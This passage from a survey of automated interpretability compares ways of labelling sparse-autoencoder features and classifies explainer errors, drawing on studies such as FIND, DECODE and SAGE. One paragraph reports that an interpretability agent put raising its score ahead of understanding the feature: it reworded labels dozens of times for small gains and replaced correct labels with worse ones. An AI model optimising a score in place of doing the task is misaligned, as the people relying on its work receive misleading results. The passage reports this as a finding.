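The score is high if boosting the feature makes the model write text that suggests the label. A strong enough boost can make a model repeat one word, which is easy to describe but not informative. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare features only when the boosts shift the model's next-token probabilities by the same amount.

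One feature in Gemma makes the model write words about reputation, so a label based on its effect is short and clear. The feature fires where such words are likely to come next, but those contexts have no simple description, and a label based on them scored only 0.6 on detection. Across features, fuzzing and intervention scores had a slight negative correlation. The two scores were for different labels, one written from inputs and the other from effects, so this doesn't show that accurate input labels predict effects badly. A feature's input label may score poorly because its inputs are harder to describe than its effects.

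Gur-Arieh and colleagues developed two cheap ways to write labels from effects. The first multiplies a feature's direction $v$ by the matrix $W_U$ that the model uses to turn its final activation into a score for each token:

$$w = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(v)$$

The highest and lowest entries of $w$ show which tokens the feature promotes or suppresses, and an explainer writes a label from those tokens. The second method amplifies the feature on 32 random prompts and records which tokens' scores change most.

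For their output test, Gur-Arieh and colleagues amplified the labeled feature and two random features, then asked a judge which of the three resulting sets of text matched the label. A random guess would be right one time in three. Labels written from the excerpts that most activated a feature did better on the input test, and labels written from the feature's effects on output did better on the output test, by as much as 15 to 30 percentage points. Labels that combined both kinds of evidence usually did best on both tests, and for Gemma 2 they beat the best single method by 6 to 10 percentage points. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe their output test as fairly noisy, and their methods work badly for features that no token expresses, such as position in a text.

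They also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 features, using only labels that had passed both tests. The labels were similar for 41 features. For 23, they described different aspects that made sense together, and for another 23, the output label was a broader version of the input label. The remaining 13 had no clear connection. In one example from the first group of 23, the feature fires on text about business and competition, and it promotes the idea of war in the model's output. Only the two labels together show that the feature is about phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

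### When a label predicts inputs but not effects

A label such as "competitive business language" that doesn't mention war is lossy rather than wrong if it is meant only to describe what activates the feature. It describes that correctly but omits the feature's effect. The improvement from combined labels supports this reading, because a faithful but incomplete label should get better when an explainer adds the missing part.

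The same label is false if it states or implies that the feature makes the model write about business, because amplifying the feature makes the model write about war. Most labels are noun phrases that don't specify whether they describe the text that activates the feature or the feature's effect on the model's output, so the reader has to guess.

A label can also describe a feature's effects accurately but misdescribe what activates it. Suppose the "stop" feature fires after "don't" and "won't" whatever the subject, but makes the model more likely to continue with "believing" or "you're nearly there". The label "encouragement to persist" would then fit the continuations the feature promotes, but not the text that activates it.

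Training an explainer to do better on one of these tests can make its labels worse on the other. He et al. varied how many candidate labels their explainer wrote for each feature before selecting the one that led to the highest activation. Going from two candidates to ten made the labels better at producing activating text but steadily worse at predicting the effects of intervening on the feature. They suggest that selecting for activation favours labels that list trigger words over labels that describe the feature's broader meaning.

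A failed intervention is weaker evidence than a successful one. The label may be right even though the feature has too little influence to change the output alone, as with single neurons in GPT-2 XL, or the model may not use the feature for the task the researchers chose. A successful intervention can also mislead, because boosting a feature far above its usual value shows what the feature can make the model do, which may differ from its effect on ordinary text.

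### The generator's own idea of the concept

Tests with generated text don't depend on a scorer's guesses about activations, but they do depend on the assumptions of the model that writes the text. A language model asked for encouragement will probably produce stock phrases such as "don't stop now". Suppose the feature would fire on 5% of encouraging sentences written by people but 30% of those written by the model. The false label would then pass the five-sentence test 83% of the time instead of 23%. The excerpts that misled the explainer were also stock examples of encouragement, so the test may repeat the original mistake.

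Instructions can make this worse. Gur-Arieh and colleagues prompted the generator for sentences that include the label's words and interpret it literally. If a label lists trigger words, the generator will therefore copy them into the test, while an accurate description of a pattern may not produce any triggers. Generators also misinterpret some labels. GPT-3.5 couldn't reliably follow labels about spelling because it has no direct access to the letters in a token, so Huang and colleagues checked those cases with a program.

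Gur-Arieh and colleagues offer some evidence that sentences a language model writes about a concept can fail to activate the feature labeled with it. They tried to activate 1,850 SAE features in Gemma 2 2B that Neuronpedia listed as "dead", meaning that no text in its collection had activated them. For each feature, they tried 150 sentences that a language model wrote from output-based labels and 1,450 sequences of tokens taken directly from the feature's effects. They activated 62% of the features in the model's main stream of activations, but only 9% of those in its MLP layers, where the neurons are. Just 12% of the successes came from the written sentences, though the token sequences had many more attempts. In 73% of the successes, a single token after the marker that opens a text was enough.

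Researchers could instead search existing text for passages that fit a label, as Huang and colleagues searched for text that activated a neuron. That would avoid the generator's stock phrases, but somebody would still have to decide which passages fit. For a label such as "pizza and related food items", two careful judges could choose different passages and get different values for precision.

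## What kinds of mistakes explainers make and whether more words or more tests remove them

Precision and recall measure how often a label fails. The kind of mistake is better evidence of the cause, because compression and expectation produce different mistakes, and longer labels and new tests affect those mistakes differently.

### Five kinds of error

Suppose again that the "stop" feature fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't" and makes the model more likely to write "believing" next. An explainer could mislabel the feature in at least five ways.

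| Error | Example | Prediction if the cause is compression | Prediction if the cause is expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | No mention of "believing" | A longer label adds the missing fact | A longer label adds it only if an observer would guess it |
| Too broad | "the word *stop*" | A longer label restores the missing condition | The label names a familiar category and stays there |
| Too narrow | "*stop* after *don't*" | A longer label lists more cases | Extra words describe the typical case further |
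| False but plausible | "encouragement to persist" | Rare, because a faithful label asserts nothing false | Common, and in the direction an observer would guess |
| Too few examples | "*stop* in song lyrics", written from five lyrics | Length makes no difference, but more random excerpts help | Typical details fill the gap until an excerpt contradicts them |

Labels that are too broad or too narrow also omit a condition or a case, but they have their own rows because testers can measure them with precision and recall. "Omission" here covers anything else a label leaves out, such as a second meaning or an effect on the output. Having too few examples can cause any of the other four errors, so a study that sorts labels only by what is wrong with them won't count it.

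### Functions with known descriptions

Nobody knows the correct label for most real features. In *FIND*, Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by building more than 2,000 small functions themselves, so they knew what each one did. Some perform arithmetic or rearrange the letters of a word. Others imitate parts of a language model, for example by scoring how closely a word relates to a hidden concept or by mapping a country to its capital. Some functions have exceptions, so one might return the capital of every country outside Asia. A language model acting as an agent could run a function on inputs of its choosing before describing it.

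The best agent, which used GPT-4, failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. It was much better at getting the general idea of a function than the details. On functions that manipulate text, a judge read the agent's description and picked which of three input-output pairs matched it. The judge was right 82% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. When the agent had to write a program that reproduced the outputs exactly, it succeeded 23% of the time. Writing code adds its own difficulties, but a description can also be too vague to reproduce the outputs and still be enough to pick the matching pair.

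Schwettmann and colleagues conclude that the descriptions capture a function's overall behaviour but miss local details, such as a short interval of numbers on which the function behaves differently. Their test for factual relations penalizes such omissions only lightly, because when a relation has an exception, just two of its ten test items come from the exceptional region. A description that ignores the exception can still score 80%.

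Compression would explain a missed exception, but two of the printed transcripts show errors it can't explain. In one, the hidden concept was road transport. The agent found that "bus" scored 0.98 and "train" only 0.13, yet it described the concept as ground transportation vehicles, a familiar category that includes trains. "Road vehicles" would have been shorter and more accurate.

In the other transcript, a function dropped from 9.7 to 0.7 around $x = 5.7$. The agent had measured 8.05 at 5 and 1.23 at 7, but wrote that the drop lay between −6 and 0. It seems to have misread its own data. The correct numbers would have taken no more words, and no observer would have expected the wrong ones, so neither lossy compression nor simulating human expectations explains the error. The weaker Llama 2 agents often invented a function's outputs without running it.

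### Counting errors in real labels

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, asked three interpretability researchers to sort all 16,384 features of an SAE for Gemma 2 9B. Each feature came with 20 excerpts, chosen from both strong and weak activations, and labels by three different language models. The experts assigned each feature to one of five categories:

- well explained
- missed syntax, where the labels omit a shared surface pattern such as a prefix
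- missed context, where they omit a shared topic, domain or tone
- noisy activation, where the excerpts have no coherent pattern
- incoherent splitting, where two features divide one concept arbitrarily

In one example of incoherent splitting, a feature fires on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which has its own feature. A label for either feature can look right until someone compares the two features.

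| Category | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | 51% | 46% | 45% |
| Noisy activation | 43% | 45% | 46% |
| Missed syntax | 0.4% | 7.2% | 5.0% |
| Missed context | 4.5% | 1.5% | 3.6% |
| Incoherent splitting | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

All three experts attributed most failures to the SAE and only a small share to the explainers. The exact percentages aren't very reliable, because each expert sorted only about 100 features by hand and a classifier extended those judgments to the rest. The researchers later built a reference set of 233 features, which one of them labelled with help from Claude Opus 4.8. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the experts' judgments scored 0.60 to 0.65 against this set, and the classifier's scored 0.23 to 0.29. But the main finding doesn't depend on the classifier. Among the failures the experts identified by hand, excluding incoherent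 splitting, noise accounted for 16 of 21 for the first expert, 20 of 29 for the second and 25 of 31 for the third.

The categories can't show how many labels were false. Both kinds of explainer error are omissions, so a reviewer would probably classify "encouragement to persist" as missed syntax because the label doesn't mention "don't" or "won't". The noisy category may also include some explainer errors. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that features with several meanings, and features best described by their effect on the output, may need their own category.

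Explainers label noisy features too, and those labels are likely to be false or incomplete, as are labels for neurons with several meanings. Scores often don't reveal the problem. When the researchers replaced the experts with fixed score thresholds, 58% of the noisy features in the reference set were classed as well explained.

Expectation also affected a reviewer. Before looking at the excerpts, one expert read the phrases on which the three explainers agreed. For one feature the phrase was "missing". The expert looked for that idea, found few matches and rejected the labels, but later noticed that the excerpts expressed it in other ways, such as "citation omitted". The expert reversed three such judgments. The two experts who read the excerpts first did not have this problem.

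A smaller study does count false labels. In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Parkhamchuk and Payne examined the first 50 features of an SAE for Gemma 2 2B. They labelled the features with Delphi, EleutherAI's software for writing and scoring labels, using Claude Haiku 4.5 as the explainer. They rejected 19 of the 50 labels:

| Fault | Labels |
|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 |
| Described the inputs of a feature that is mainly about the output | 7 |
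| Factually wrong | 2 |
| Unclear or too long | 3 |

Only two labels were false by this count, and one of those is debatable. The debatable label described a feature as detecting short substrings, when the feature fires on tokens that end in "u". Those tokens are short substrings, so the label may be far too broad rather than false. The other label attributed a feature's activations to the word "on", when the feature responds to nouns about television. That mistake is plausible because "on" often comes before "television" and "TV".

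The seven labels for output features could count as omissions or as false claims, depending on whether readers take them to describe inputs or effects. Counting all seven as false would raise the number of false labels from 2 to 9 of 50. That range is rough, because the sample is small and comes from a single layer.

### Why careful human labels scored lower

Parkhamchuk and Payne then built an agent to fix these faults. It could write test sentences, sample weaker activations and boost a feature while the model generated text. They compared its labels with Delphi's and with labels from human interpretability experts, who could run similar tests on Neuronpedia. The table gives average scores on 27 features. The third metric measures how similar a language model's numerical representation of a label is to its representations of the excerpts.

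| Labels from | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding similarity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

The experts scored below both automated methods and had the best label for only one feature, but their labels were not necessarily less accurate. (The 58% in the post's summary is their score for detection alone.) For one feature, Delphi's label, "so far", scored 97.5% on detection, while the expert's label, which covered "so far", "thus far" and "to date", scored 59%. Any excerpt that fits Delphi's label also fits the expert's, so if the feature also activates on the additional cases, a careful scorer should have done at least as well with the longer label. The qualifications in the expert's label apparently led the scorer, a language model, to make errors.

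More than 98% of a feature's activations fall outside the strongest group, and Parkhamchuk and Payne describe these weaker activations as much noisier than the top excerpts. A label that accounts for them is more complicated and harder for the scorer to apply. An expert recognized that one feature anticipates a next token related to applications. The expert's label scored 55% on detection, while Delphi's description of the feature's inputs scored 85.5%.

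They interpret the results as weak evidence that the quality of the SAE limits how well any label can score. Some of their data support this. Delphi's average score fell from 89.5% for features that fire mostly on one token to 76.2% for those that fire on many, and the agent's and experts' scores fell too. But the scorer is a better explanation than poor features for the gap between the experts and Delphi, because both labelled the same features.

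Adding a true case to a label makes it less lossy but may lower its score. So if scores stay flat or fall when explainers are allowed longer labels, that doesn't show that the extra words were guesses.

### More words from the same evidence

The cleanest test for compression is to give an explainer the same excerpts but let it write a longer label. The calculations on lossy codes showed that a faithful label should then keep improving, while one based only on visible clues should stop improving once it includes them all. Van der Ben and colleagues ran a simple version of this test, in which Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini saw the ten strongest excerpts for each feature and wrote labels of either one to two sentences or at most ten words.

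The ten-word limit lowered simulation scores for both explainers on Apertus-8B, a Swiss open model, and may have lowered detection scores too. This is what we would expect if compressing a label removes useful information. The limit made little difference on Pythia-160M, either because ten words were enough to convey the information the explainers had or because the extra words added little that the scorer could use.

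The experiment can't rule out that even Apertus was guessing from expectation. A second sentence might add details that usually accompany the theme, and these will often be correct and raise the score. Guessing and faithful compression should give different results only with longer labels, or on features that do something unexpected. Van der Ben and colleagues compared only two fairly short formats on randomly chosen features, because they wanted to know whether GPT-4o-mini's longer labels were distorting the comparison between explainers.

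Changing the explainer while keeping the same excerpts had little effect on average scores. On Apertus, GPT-4o-mini's labels averaged 0.71 on simulation and Gemini's averaged 0.67. Their scores agreed less well for individual features. The intraclass correlation, which is the share of variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features, was 0.44 for simulation and 0.85 for detection. The choice of explainer can therefore change a single feature's score with little effect on the average. This doesn't show which explainer was guessing, since two faithful explainers might omit different details.

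More words can also make a label worse for the reader. One label that Parkhamchuk and Payne rejected used most of its 89 words to repeat the evidence, listing days of the week and time ranges. They replaced it with a short phrase about temporal information in formal event announcements.

### More tests

New evidence can fill in an omission, but it can also correct an expectation, as "the bleeding won't stop" does for the theme of encouragement. So improvement after more rounds of testing doesn't alone show that a label's original error came from compression.

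*SAGE* illustrates this. Its agent starts with several hypotheses about a feature, writes a sentence to test each one, measures the activation, and then accepts, rejects or revises the hypothesis. The comparison with Neuronpedia's method used GPT-5 as the explainer on both sides and covered ten features in each of four layers of three models. These are the averages over the 12 layers:

| Measure | Neuronpedia's method | *SAGE* |
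|---|---|---|
| Share of sentences written from the label that strongly activate the feature | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| Correlation between predicted and real activations | 0.64 | 0.71 |

The first measure nearly doubled, while the second improved only slightly. Part of the larger gain may come from the method, because the agent accepts a hypothesis when a sentence written to fit it strongly activates the feature, which is almost the same test as the first measure. The final labels also tend to be longer than Neuronpedia's, so the averages don't separate the effect of more words from the effect of more evidence.

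One case does separate the two causes, compression and expectation. Neuronpedia's label for a feature in Qwen3-4B described English negative contractions with "n't". The agent in *SAGE* tried "won't" and "don't", but neither activated the feature, which responds only to "can't". A correct label, such as "the ending of *can't*", needs fewer words than the wrong one, so a lack of room can't explain the error. GPT-5 had probably seen examples of "can't" and generalized to negative contractions. Expectation therefore seems a more likely cause of the overly broad label than compression.

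In *SAGE*, increasing the number of starting hypotheses from five to ten raised prediction accuracy from 0.648 to 0.664, but increasing it to fifteen raised accuracy only to 0.667. The later hypotheses were often redundant, so adding more doesn't necessarily lead to more informative tests.

*Multi-shot AutoInterp* describes a similar agent and reports 7.7% greater prediction accuracy than current methods on hard-to-interpret SAE features. The agent also found good labels for some features the researchers had found opaque, including one that fires on tokens expressing a parallel between concepts. The researchers argue that many features seem uninterpretable only because explainers get a single attempt. If so, some features that the experts in *DECODE* called noisy may have a pattern that nobody has found yet.

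The agent that Parkhamchuk and Payne built had comparable tools but scored slightly lower on average than Delphi. It did fix some labels, such as when it replaced "on" with television-related nouns. Testing corrected a false claim there that adding words probably would not have corrected. But the agent also put raising its score ahead of investigating the feature. In one run it tested four theories, then tried to reword the label 45 times for a gain of about 2%. In several others it reached a correct label and then revised it into a worse one. It rarely used the tool for boosting features, because labels about outputs don't score well. A simple script that tried several strategies and kept the highest-scoring label beat both the agent and Delphi.

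The results from *FIND* suggest that the choice of evidence matters more than the number of tests. *FIND* tested GPT-4 with a fixed set of examples, with inputs it chose itself, and with both. Each fixed set had ten examples, two of them relevant to the function. The scores below come from the test in which a judge picks one of three options.

| Type of function | Chooses own inputs | Fixed examples only | Fixed examples, then own inputs |
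|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden concept | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Factual relation | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.92 |

Two relevant examples helped agents identify hidden concepts more than all their own experiments did, and further experiments did not help. Agents tended to start with simple words such as "apple", "dog" and "car", which are no use for identifying a function that responds to arachnids or the *New York Times*. For factual relations, experiments raised the score from 0.74 to 0.92, possibly because some relations have exceptions that a fixed set of examples might miss. An agent's expectations therefore limit its tests too, because it can rule out only the possibilities it thinks to try.

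### Errors from too few examples

A label can also be wrong because the examples were unrepresentative, even if the explainer reads them perfectly and can write a long label. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) worked out how large this error can be for image classifiers when the method chooses the best-matching concept from a fixed list.

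Suppose that such a method compares a neuron with every concept in a list $C$ on $n$ randomly chosen images and measures how often the neuron and the concept agree. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every measured agreement rate is within

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the true rate. The chosen concept is then at most $2r$ worse than the best one on the list. With 1,000 concepts, 1,000 images and 95% confidence, $r$ is 0.073, so the chosen concept could be up to 15 percentage points worse than the best. With 100,000 images the limit is 1.5 points. Ten images give an $r$ of 0.73, which guarantees nothing. The longer the list of candidates, the more images the method needs, because a wrong concept has more chances to fit by luck.

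Measuring a label's precision takes far more data when the concept is rare, because precision depends only on the inputs that fit the label. (Yan and colleagues call it recall, because they treat the neuron as a classifier of the concept.) If a concept appears in one image out of 1,000, a set of 10,000 images contains about ten examples, and the measured precision of that one label could be off by as much as 0.43 at 95% confidence.

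In their simulations, the overall agreement rate converged fastest, even for a rare concept, but it is nearly useless for such concepts. The simulated neuron fired on 5% of inputs, and the concept appeared in 0.1%. The two agreed on 95.08% of inputs, while a label that matched no inputs would have agreed with the neuron on 95%.

These guarantees require random samples, and most explainers see a feature's strongest excerpts instead. Let $t$ be some property of the feature and $\hat{t}_S$ the value that a label implies when the explainer has seen the excerpts $S$. The average squared error over many draws of excerpts is

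$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{t}_S - t)^2\big] = \big(\mathbb{E}[\hat{t}_S] - t\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\hat{t}_S)$$

A label's error has two parts, variance and bias. Variance comes from sampling, and more excerpts reduce it. Bias is consistent across samples. For example, if 28% of a feature's activations fall on encouraging text but its strongest excerpts are all pep talks, every sample of those excerpts leads to a label that implies 100%. The variance is zero, but the label is off by 72 percentage points. A stable label can therefore be wrong, and more excerpts of the same kind won't correct it.

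Labelling a feature several times from different draws of excerpts gives an estimate of how much its label varies. Van der Ben and colleagues labelled each feature five times, each time from ten of the 100 strongest excerpts. On Pythia, labels from different draws had an average similarity of 0.89, on a scale where identical texts score 1. When the excerpts stayed the same and the explainer changed, the similarity was 0.85, compared with 0.94 for deliberate paraphrases. The choice of explainer therefore mattered at least as much as the choice of strong excerpts. Some of this is style, since GPT-4o-mini writes longer labels than Gemini, and the measure doesn't show which differences affect whether a label is true.

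Scores were much less stable than labels. For one Pythia feature, three of the five draws produced the same printed label, about algebraic equations, variable assignments and mathematical expressions. The simulation scores for those three draws were 0.25, 0.73 and −0.01. Since the wording hardly changed, van der Ben and colleagues attribute the variation to the excerpts used for scoring.

Drawing more excerpts from one source may never reveal that a label is too narrow. Another feature received a label about bacteria and infection when the excerpts came from a general collection of text, and one about computer viruses when they came from computer code. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest that the feature represents a broader idea of infection, which would make both labels too narrow. Similarly, no single collection revealed all the patterns of the BERT neuron that fired on questions about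 songs.

Yan and colleagues also propose a way to report this uncertainty. They repeatedly resample the images, choose a concept each time, and combine the results into a set that contains the right concept with a guaranteed probability. If the set for a neuron were "dog", "husky" and "wolf", a reader would know that the data weren't enough to choose among them. Neuronpedia's labels have no such warning, so a reader can't tell whether a label is based on ten excerpts or ten thousand.

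### What the studies found for each error

| Error | How common it was | Effect of more words | Effect of more or better evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 7 of 50 labels missed a feature's role in the output; agents in *FIND* missed exceptions | Not measured separately | Experiments helped with factual relations, but agents rarely tested effects on output |
| Too broad | 7 of 50 labels, together with those that were too narrow | A ten-word limit lowered some scores on one model of two | *SAGE* narrowed "n't" to "can't" without needing more words |
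| Too narrow | Included in the same 7 | An expert's fuller label for "so far" scored lower | Other collections of text revealed missing cases |
| False but plausible | 2 of 50 labels, one of them debatable; *DECODE* has no category for it | No study shows an improvement | An agent replaced "on" with television-related nouns |
| Too few examples | Not counted | None expected | Random error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, but the bias from using top excerpts remains |
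| No clear pattern in the feature | 43% to 46% of features in *DECODE*, mostly by classifier | None expected | *Multi-shot AutoInterp* found patterns in some features that had seemed opaque |
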